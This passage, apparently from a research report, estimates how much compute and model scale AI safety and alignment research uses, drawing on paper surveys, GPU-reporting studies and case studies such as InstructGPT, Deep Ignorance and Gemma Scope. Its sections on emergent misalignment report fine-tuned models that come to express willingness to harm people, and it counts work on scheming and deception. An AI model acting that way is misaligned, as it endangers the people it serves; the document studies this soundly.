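Researchers who study a model's internal activity generally need its parameters, so outsiders have to use an open-weight model or one they trained themselves. The same is largely true of alignment training, although some companies offer limited retraining through an API. Interpretability and alignment training together make up 53% of the safety papers in this survey and 48% in the three-conference survey. So for about half of the conference literature, a more capable closed model would have been little use as the main object of study, at least to researchers outside the company that built it.

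Silva and Oduro count interpretability research as safety even when it uses toy models, so their data don't distinguish a two-layer network from a model with 70 billion parameters. There is some direct evidence that the models used in interpretability research were often well behind the best. Among 184 papers from a 2024 survey of the subfield, only a small group studied language models that scored 70% or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One reason may be that few open-weight models were that capable at the time.

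The other categories are even less informative. Automated metrics could mean a five-minute test on a laptop or a benchmark run on fifty models. Attacks that only involve writing prompts need no access to parameters, but attacks that compute how a small change to the prompt would affect the output do. Companies have abundant evidence from deployed systems and outsiders rarely do, yet under 1% of safety papers draw on it. Either companies seldom use it in conference papers, or they publish too few papers to show up in the total.

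Research on the most severe risks is also rare. In Silva and Oduro's survey, 28 papers (1.3%) fall under control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. In the three-conference survey, 101 papers (4.3%) fall under the same four headings. The difference may arise partly because only the three-conference survey includes 2026, and partly because the two surveys define their subfields differently. So little of this work appears at the conferences that neither sample can show whether it needs frontier models.

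### What counts as safety

The definition of safety can change a count far more than the choice of language model does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for safety and ethics keywords and then had a language model remove irrelevant matches. They used a broad definition of safety that includes the robustness of ordinary image classifiers. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of these safety papers in their own data. Under their narrower definition, which centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, 27% of the 1,882 counted as safety, 31% as reliability and explainability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

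The narrower definition of safety research depends partly on the kind of model used, which is a problem for a study of model scale. Silva and Oduro's rules classify research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors, as reliability if it uses a narrow vision model and as safety if it uses a large language model. If one group tests a defence on a small image classifier and another tests the same idea on a language model with 7 billion parameters, only the second paper counts as safety. The typical safety paper therefore appears to use larger models partly because the rules exclude many papers with small ones. The broad definition includes both papers, so it would make the models used in safety research look smaller even though the research itself was the same.

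In *How we define AI safety tools*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a wider definition that includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and gives their share of the world total as 21%, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Silva and Oduro found 900 safety papers for 2020 to 2024. ETO's wider definition and its coverage of many more publications both contribute to this sixtyfold difference. A claim about what "most safety research" needs could easily be true of one set of papers but false of the other.

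### How reliable the labels are

Silva and Oduro published the most thorough checks. They had a second model, Google's Gemma 4, repeat the classification on samples of 400 and 454 papers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety at all, with a kappa of 0.89. In a second step, they judged whether that concern was at least as important to the paper as its other goals, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Agreement on this step was 85%, but kappa was only 0.46. Those two values imply that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement, which is high because most papers pass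 the test.

One author reviewed the 34 disagreements on the second step and agreed with the original model on 29, so the final count is probably better than the kappa suggests. But the author saw only cases where the models disagreed, and both models could have made the same mistakes because they read the same abstracts with the same instructions. The published checks cover subfields and social harms but not methods or evidence, so nobody has tested the 37.6% figure for model internals this way.

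The instructions for the three-conference survey and the model's reasoning for each paper are public, so others can look for errors, but the post about the survey gives no error rate for the safety label. The Claude database has no reported check of its labels or scores.

Abstracts are a poor way to learn how researchers ran their experiments, though they may be enough to identify a paper's topic. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that, among papers that tested reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. A survey that read only abstracts would have missed about nine in ten of these disclosures.

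### Old models presented as current

The Claude database's author complains in a footnote that some academic papers treat results from models more than a year old as if they described the current state of AI. The author does not object to research on small models, only to academics who "pretend old models are cutting edge". The post gives no count to support this impression, but researchers have measured something similar in other fields.

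Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. The median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best public model at the time on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, almost half the distance between the original GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5. This gap is uncertain because most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may overstate the gap, or researchers careful enough to report a date may also choose newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

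Old models are common in published comparisons. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that 68.7% of comparative studies published in 2026 tested models at least a year old. Most of the sample is journal articles, so the models' ages include a long wait for publication. In 2023, the median model was 142 days old in preprints and 261 days old in journal articles. Safety researchers publish mainly through conferences, preprints and web posts, which suggests a shorter delay. The complaint is therefore plausible for safety papers, but how often it applies to them is unknown.

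### Reading full papers for model names

A survey of safety papers could record model sizes, as Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) did for language processing research in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They used a version of Gemma 4 to list every model that researchers ran in 74,029 papers published since 2018, based on the full text without the bibliographies. They checked 425 of the extracted models by hand and found that 94.6% were correct. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) applies a similar approach to the graphics processors named in 13,921 papers.

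Dong and colleagues found that 47.8% of papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used an open-weight language model. The median size of the open-weight models was 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on a single research GPU. The mean was 24.9 billion because a minority of papers used much larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model appeared in 4,605 papers, compared with 12,198 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

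This collection includes some safety papers, but Dong and colleagues do not report them separately. Their whole extraction ran on four GPUs, so repeating it for the 2,300 or so safety papers that the three-conference survey retrieved would take little compute. It would give sizes only for open-weight models, since companies rarely disclose the size of closed ones. The extraction also does not record what each model was used for, so a model that only graded answers would count like any other.

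## Compute used in individual alignment experiments

The compute used in an experiment depends on both the model's size and the number of tokens researchers run through it, so two papers that use the same 8-billion-parameter model can differ a thousandfold in compute. A few well-known alignment papers disclose enough to work out a total. The four cases here cover fine-tuning an existing model, training one on human feedback, pretraining models from scratch, and interpreting trained ones. They are not a representative sample, and researchers who publish their compute may differ from those who don't, so these figures show how widely compute varies, but not how much a typical alignment paper uses.

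### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and found that the models then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. One of them was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, list its fine-tuning as one pass over about 6,000 examples.

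The missing number is the length of an example. Each one contains a request, an unfinished piece of code and its completion, so 500 tokens is a reasonable assumption, which makes 3 million tokens in all. By the 6ND rule, the run cost

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 24 minutes on one H100 at 400 teraflop/s. If the examples were half or twice as long, the compute would halve or double.

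Li and colleagues list the method as full fine-tuning, which changes all 32 billion parameters. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) says that the original study used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. LoRA saves about a third of the arithmetic because it does not compute how each frozen parameter should change. That would reduce the compute to 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

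The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA matters much more for memory than for compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning with a standard optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes, which requires seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. With LoRA, the frozen weights take two bytes per parameter, or 64 gigabytes, and just fit on one.

Small fine-tuning runs are easy to repeat with variations. Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, fine-tuned twelve combinations of model and dataset. The models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and each dataset contained either insecure code or one of three kinds of bad advice. At 500 tokens per example, a high estimate for the short pieces of advice, all twelve runs total about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than eight H100-hours. In a further experiment, they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content,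 which cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used LoRA to fine-tune models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with the same task as the training data, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. They also built a version of the effect in GPT-2-small, which has about 124 million parameters, using an artificial language in which a "misaligned" answer was one of two equally valid answers. The language contains nothing harmful, but it is enough to study how a trained habit spreads.

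Small models do not always reproduce the original result, however. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the effect in both runs. Size was not the only factor, since the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS never showed it and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed it in only one run. When they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned by the study's main test. That test asks about harm and safety, which overlaps with what the medical data teaches directly. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 got worse.

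Memory is the obstacle for a small group that wants to test the effect above 200 billion parameters, and FLOP figures don't measure it. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it takes about as many FLOP as fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, its weights fill nine 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Testing can also take more compute than training. Schreiber and Goldstein scored over a million responses. Generating a million responses of 100 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model would take 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about eleven times as much as the single fine-tuning run above.

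### Training on human feedback

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used far more compute. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang et al. (2022) started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked outputs from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

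Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day:

10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP), and reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP). Pretraining GPT-3, the starting model, had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP), so the two alignment stages together added 1.8% to the pretraining compute.

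These figures also show that an outsider who estimates compute from the number of examples can be badly wrong. Dividing 4.2 × 10²⁰ by 6 × 175 billion gives about 400 million training tokens, or about 31,000 for each of the roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the training must have gone over each example many times. Assuming one pass of 500 tokens per example would have given an estimate about sixty times too low. The estimate for *Emergent Misalignment* is more reliable because the number of passes is known.

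Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost of alignment was modest compared with pretraining. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model they had trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. So the main finding, that human feedback makes a model much better at following instructions, did not depend on the largest model. Most researchers at the time still could not have done the project, because only OpenAI could retrain GPT-3 in this way.

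### Pretraining models from scratch

Some questions can't be answered with an existing model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data produces a model that outsiders cannot easily retrain to be dangerous. The researchers had to control all of the training data, so they did their own pretraining. They came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

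Each model has about 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The usual rule would give 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues measured a higher cost per token, 8.32 times the number of parameters instead of 6, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. One model therefore cost

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²² FLOP

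Their H100s averaged 558 teraflop/s, which makes 15,632 GPU-hours per model, or about five days on their cluster of 128.

The experiment compares five versions of a model, one trained on unfiltered data and four with different combinations of filters. If versions with the same first training stage shared a single run of that stage, the five took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP in total. If the team trained each one separately, they took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole comparison therefore used between a third and a half of GPT-3's training compute.

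The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards. An attack of that length on a model this size takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute used to pretrain it. A group that only wanted to test the published models would therefore need a tiny fraction of the original compute.

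The filtering is another case where FLOP and hardware use diverge. Building and running the most demanding filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of one training run, but the filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU time of a training run. Part of the work was keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs probably did little for much of that time, though a lab renting them by the hour would still have paid for it.

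### Interpreting a finished model

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks used to pick out recognisable concepts in a model's activity. Each autoencoder reads the activity at one place in the model, expresses it using a few entries from a large dictionary, and tries to reconstruct the original from them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for every layer of two models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of a 27-billion-parameter model.

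A single autoencoder is affordable. The 9-billion-parameter model represents each token with 3,584 numbers at most of these places. An autoencoder with 131,072 dictionary entries has one set of weights for reading them and another for writing them back, so it has about 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 = 940 million parameters. Training on 8 billion tokens costs

6 × (9.4 × 10⁸) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Lieberum and colleagues report that each batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that speed, the whole run takes about a day.

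Gemma Scope took a lot of compute because it contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which is at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. A single autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model needs about 100 tebibytes if its activations are saved to disk, so a university group with enough GPUs might still not have the storage.

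Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Like the original, it includes both autoencoders, which reconstruct the activity of part of a network, and transcoders, which approximate what that part computes. Estimating the training compute in FLOP would also require knowing the number of autoencoders and transcoders, their sizes and their training tokens.

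### A spread of five powers of ten

| Work | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, one 32B model | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0002% | Assumed token count |
| Li and colleagues, twelve fine-tuned models | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.004% | Assumed token count |
| Ouyang and colleagues, demonstrations | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% | Reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% | Reported |
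| O'Brien and colleagues, one model | 3.1 × 10²² | 10% | Reported |
| Lieberum and colleagues, whole collection | Over 6.3 × 10²² | Over 20% | Reported share of GPT-3 |

Compute differs by a factor of about 100,000 between the smallest and largest entries. A two- or threefold error in the assumed token count makes little difference to a range that wide.

What counts as part of an experiment matters more. The table leaves out the pretraining of any model that already existed. Including GPT-3's pretraining would move InstructGPT from the middle of the table to the top, at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Totals for the fine-tuning studies would rise even more steeply, because those studies started from models that Alibaba and other companies had already pretrained. Leaving pretraining out is appropriate for estimating the compute a group needs once a suitable model is available, but not for estimating how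 much compute the result depended on.

The table also mostly counts final runs. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 159,000 GPU-hours, enough to train ten of their models from scratch. The five versions they compare account for 50,000 to 78,000 of those hours. The rest may have gone on failed runs, other experiments or a higher price, so a project's total compute may be two or three times that of its main results.

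### Closed models and dollar budgets

Training compute can't be calculated from parameter and token counts when the model's size is secret. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on two open-weight models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, and on GPT-4.1, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. They could count their own training tokens, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4.1 uses per token, and the API chose the training settings automatically.

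Schreiber and Goldstein, who also fine-tuned GPT-4o, used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters to compare model sizes. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't help much in calculating compute, because GPT-4o may use only some of its parameters for each token. If it uses a tenth of them, the compute would be ten times lower than if it used them all.

The researchers know what they paid, but converting dollars into FLOP at the going rate for renting GPUs would be a mistake. Suppose a company charges $25 per million training tokens and a study's bill is $75. The study trained on 3 million tokens, but the bill would be the same whether the model had 20 billion active parameters or 200 billion. Prices also reflect the company's margin and any discount, and they can fall while the amount of computation stays the same.

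A dollar budget is still useful for showing who could have afforded the work, since a university group that can't buy a server can often find $75. It doesn't show what the group could do with the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found the point in training at which misalignment appeared in the open-weight models, but they could not have done this for GPT-4o at any budget, because OpenAI's service returned only the finished version.

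Many experiments on open-weight models also use a proprietary model whose compute can't be counted. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score answers, and Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5. The FLOP totals for such studies exclude the scoring model, which may well have used more compute than the model under study.

### A catalogue of pretraining innovations

Four cases can show a range but not a distribution. Showing a distribution requires choosing a set of results by a fixed rule and examining all of them. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for advances in pretraining in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, to find out whether limits on compute would stop researchers from finding better training methods.

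The catalogue covers 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose them because the developers had used them, not because they were highly cited. For each innovation, Barnett added up the estimated compute for every model trained for the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. Where possible, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. Some figures came from correspondence with the papers' authors.

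Compute varies even more widely across these 36 entries than across the alignment cases. Nine needed a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. The largest amount was 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, for a method that predicts several tokens at once. Among the 27 entries with non-negligible compute, the median is 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the compute required has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

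Barnett then found that about half of the innovations could have been made under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half under a cap limiting hardware to the speed of eight H100s. Barnett's table supports both figures, with some qualifications. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 21 of the 36 innovations used less, but that count includes the nine with negligible compute. Only 12 of the other 27 used less than GPT-2. The hardware figure is based on the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives a speed, 13 of which are within the limit.

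The fine-tuning studies and the demonstration stage of InstructGPT used less compute than GPT-2, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, *Deep Ignorance* and Gemma Scope used more and would exceed a cap set at that level. A limit of eight H100s would restrict researchers less if they were willing to wait. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model would take 81 days on eight H100s instead of five days on 128, though the full set of five would take at least eight months.

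Barnett cautions that such compute figures leave out failed experiments and the earlier research an innovation built on, so they understate the compute that went into it. But they may overstate what the innovation required, because a researcher with less compute might have used smaller models or stopped unpromising runs sooner. Barnett also excluded everything done after pretraining, where much alignment work takes place, and methods that closed labs never published.

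The approach would work well for alignment too. A catalogue could start from the safety methods that developers say they use in their current models and trace each one to the paper that introduced it. Selecting papers by use would also include methods that selecting by citation count would miss. Findings such as emergent misalignment would need a separate rule, because developers don't build findings into models as they do methods.

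Each entry would need more columns than Barnett's, covering the compute for the final experiments, the hardware, the pretraining of any model the researchers started from, and the tokens sent to closed models. Asking researchers about their failed runs would also help. A few dozen entries could show whether the compute behind useful alignment results is growing as fast as pretraining compute.

### Whether small budgets reflect choice or constraint

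Even a complete catalogue would not show why a budget was small. Researchers may use weak models because they are cheap, convenient and good enough, and labour is the bottleneck. Or they may have wanted to run larger experiments but been unable to pay for them. More compute would add little to safety research in the first case and a lot in the second.

Most of the fine-tuning work appears to use little compute by choice. At $3 an hour, the 24-minute run costs little more than a dollar, while building the dataset and interpreting the answers takes skilled people far longer. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* cites comparability with earlier studies as a reason for its choice of models, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the usual open-weight choice. A bigger budget would not have changed that. InstructGPT's small compute use also appears to have been a choice, since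 OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and could clearly have spent more than 1.8% of that model's training compute on alignment. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

Compute seems to have constrained *Deep Ignorance* much more. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once they reached 50% on a test of biological knowledge, and saved the remaining compute for experiments with filters. They did not try to match the best models of that size. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same data, would take about 156,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that is nearly the whole $476,000, for one model with nothing to compare it to. So under the same contract, the team could not have afforded to test whether filtering works as well on much larger models.

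Interpretability research faces a similar constraint, at least when it aims to cover a whole model. Lieberum and colleagues say that the high cost of a comprehensive set of autoencoders limits research outside industry. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied the method to one of the company's commercial models, suggests that finding all of a model's features could take more compute than training the model.

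In Gemma Scope, training a dictionary with a million entries on 16 billion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 9-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of that size at only three places in that model. Covering all 126 places, three in each of 42 layers, would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than the minimum compute they state for the entire collection.

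Compute constraints are probably more common than they appear from published papers. Projects that are never run for lack of compute produce no papers, and some projects that use little compute depend on one that used a lot. For example, a student can study a concept in an afternoon with an autoencoder downloaded from Gemma Scope. The resulting paper will look like evidence that interpretability needs little compute, even though Google used at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP to make the study possible.

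A better experiment can sometimes replace a larger one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently produced misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters. A group with one GPU might have tried an 8-billion-parameter model, found no effect and concluded that the problem needed more compute. Changing the training data to bad medical advice produced misalignment in much smaller models, with almost no extra compute. This result depended on someone thinking to try different data, as one would expect if labour and ideas were the bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues had no comparable shortcut because they were studying what a model learns in pretraining.

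## Hardware reported in machine learning papers and by their authors

Existing counts of the GPUs used in published research cover either machine learning in general or papers on foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. Safety papers are a small part of either group, so a median from these studies may not hold for safety research. Findings about disclosure and access are more likely to apply, because safety researchers who submit to machine learning conferences fill in the same checklists as everyone else, and those at universities often share clusters with colleagues in other fields.

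Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. They found 5,889 papers on foundation models, which rose from 2% to 35% of accepted papers over those years. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to look for the number and type of GPUs in each PDF. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

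### A median of four and a mean of 46

Among accepted papers that reported a GPU count, the median was 4 and the mean was 46.42. At least half of these papers used hardware that fits in one server, while a few used very large clusters that raised the mean. For example, the mean would be 46.42 if 99 papers used 4 GPUs each and one used 4,246.

The real distribution is even more lopsided than that. Hao and colleagues give a standard deviation of 932.74. In any set of positive numbers with mean m and standard deviation s, the largest must be at least

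(m² + s²) / m

because the squares can't add up to more than the largest number times the sum. Here that comes to about 18,800, so at least one paper has a recorded count of roughly 18,800 GPUs or more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000. The count could be a real industrial cluster, but GPT-4o mini may also have mistaken a figure in GPU-hours for a number of GPUs. About a thousand papers gave a count, so this one value would supply some 19 of the 46 GPUs in the mean. The median barely depends on it and is the safer figure.

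Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of alignment research. Four 80-gigabyte A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA or to fully fine-tune a model with somewhat under 20 billion parameters. At 40% of their peak speed, they would finish the insecure-code run on a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA in about a quarter of an hour. Pretraining a single *Deep Ignorance* model on them would take about two years.

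The typical number of GPUs changed little from 2022 to 2024, but the chips got faster. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, which covers papers at three language processing conferences, multiplies each paper's GPU count by the peak speed of the chip. The median result rose from about 91 teraflop/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 11.7% used nine or more.

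That is a 14-fold increase in five years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly five months for the training compute of notable AI models, which would be a 4,000-fold increase over five years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because training compute also grows when developers run their chips for longer. The hardware used for an ordinary paper has improved a lot but has still fallen far behind the hardware used for the largest models.

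### Topic and stage of training

Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assign each paper to one topic, one stage of a model's development and one type of method. The number of GPUs reported differed significantly only by stage, with papers on pretraining reporting more than papers on post-training (mostly fine-tuning) or inference (running a finished model). Their test compares ranks, so one paper with a very large cluster can't produce the result by itself.

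About 13.3% of the papers focused mainly on pretraining, 36.1% on post-training and 48.7% on inference. The definition of the inference stage mentions robustness and safety, so that category probably includes many safety papers. Most safety work starts from an existing model, as the emergent misalignment studies did, which suggests that it uses fewer GPUs than pretraining work.

Security, the topic closest to safety, includes adversarial robustness, privacy and secure deployment. Its papers had a lower median GPU count and lower median speed than those on other topics. Neither difference was significant, but there were few papers to compare. Language processing accounted for 86.4% of the papers and computer vision for 5.7%, which leaves fewer than 500 for all other topics, including security, explainable AI and data mining. If one in six of those gave a GPU count, only about 80 were usable,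 and security was only part of that group, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. GPU use looked higher for toolkits than for other methods, but toolkits made up only 1.5% of the papers, or perhaps 15 with a usable count.

The labels are also imprecise. A paper on getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training could count as security or as language processing, but the classifier could assign only one label.

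### What papers leave out

About 17% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection state how many GPUs they used, 24% state the type, and 13% give an inference running time. The exact percentages differ slightly between passages of the paper. GPT-4o mini may have missed some of this information, which would make the percentages too low. Authors who answered the survey gave a GPU count for 288 papers, and GPT-4o mini had found a count in 116 of those papers' PDFs.

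The paper reports a human check that should distinguish papers that omit hardware details from those where the model missed them, but the reported numbers look mislabelled. Two researchers are said to have found GPU counts in 172 PDFs, GPU types in 141 and GPU-hours in 249. These figures exactly match the numbers of papers for which the model found no value. For example, it found GPU counts in 116 of 288 papers, which leaves 172. The figures are probably counts of missing values, in which case they don't show how often the model missed details that a paper included.

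*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, which used a more carefully validated extraction, found that the share of papers giving both a GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. The extraction model matched human annotators well on 400 test papers, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.88 out of 1. The 17% figure is therefore probably too low for recent papers, though about half of them still omit the GPU model, the number of GPUs, or both.

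Published GPU counts tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues compared the published count with the author's own for 140 papers. In 65 cases (46.4%) the author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed, in 21 (15.0%) fewer, and in 54 (38.6%) the same number. The split of 65 to 21 is far too uneven to come from chance errors in authors' memories. Authors explained that some experiments were left out of the final paper. Many had also used several clusters and reported only the one that ran the largest set of experiments. Some of the gap could still come from extraction errors, if GPT-4o mini extracted only one configuration where a paper listed several.

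Even an accurate GPU count does not give a compute budget without the running time, which papers often omit. Four A100s running for two months use more than a thousand times as much compute as four running for an hour. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that, of 240 papers that reported GPUs, only 92 gave some sign of consumption, such as hours, tokens or the number of runs. If about half of all papers name their hardware and 38% of those give such a sign, roughly one paper in five offers any basis for an estimate.

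Suppose a paper accurately reports that its main model took 24 hours on eight A100s, or 192 GPU-hours. If the group first trained five versions that failed, the whole project took 1,152 GPU-hours, six times as much. Outsiders can see the difference for *Deep Ignorance* because the value of its compute contract is public, but they can't for most papers, so published budgets are best read as minimums.

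GPU counts also omit computation on an API provider's servers, so a study that sends all its prompts to a closed model through an API may list no hardware. This omission probably matters more for safety research than for machine learning as a whole. In the classification of 521 safety papers, about three-quarters of the papers compared by model access used a closed model.

### What conferences ask for

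Hao and colleagues also reviewed the eight conferences' rules on reporting compute. In its checklist, NeurIPS asks for the type of processor and its memory, the compute for each experiment and the estimated total. It also asks whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, such as for failed runs. Honest answers to that question would fix much of the under-reporting described above. ICML asks for the amount of compute and the type of hardware. ICLR and COLM, a newer conference on language models, let authors mention compute in a reproducibility statement but don't require it. The four language processing conferences share a checklist and review form, which Hao and colleagues describe as more detailed on compute than those of the other conferences.

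Papers tend to report their hardware more often at conferences that enforce reporting requirements. The rules may cause this, but conferences also differ in how many of their papers need GPUs.

In 2026, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, made a Compute Reporting Form mandatory for every submission. Only the hardware section is compulsory, and it should take about five minutes. The section on compute costs is optional, so authors can comply fully without reporting how long their experiments ran.

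Reviewers get little guidance on what to do with this information, except at COLM. COLM reminds them that few researchers have large-scale compute, and that leaving the work to those who do would "stifle innovation and understanding". It accepts that some small-scale results will fail at larger scale, but considers publishing them worth the risk. Safety research needs to take the same risk if most of its authors have four GPUs, but a mistaken result may do more harm when it is a safeguard that somebody relies on.

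None of these rules applies to alignment research published as forum posts or company reports.

### Hardware and citations

Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one between citations and total hardware speed in TFLOP/s, which also depends on the type of chip. They give no coefficients for either correlation in the text. They describe the stronger one as a pattern among institutions, where those with more compute tend to produce more cited work, so it is weaker evidence about individual papers. Highly cited papers also came from institutions with little compute.

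Citation counts were also uneven, with a mean of 40 and a median of 8. The counts date from March 2025, three months after the last conference, so the newest papers had had almost no time to be cited.

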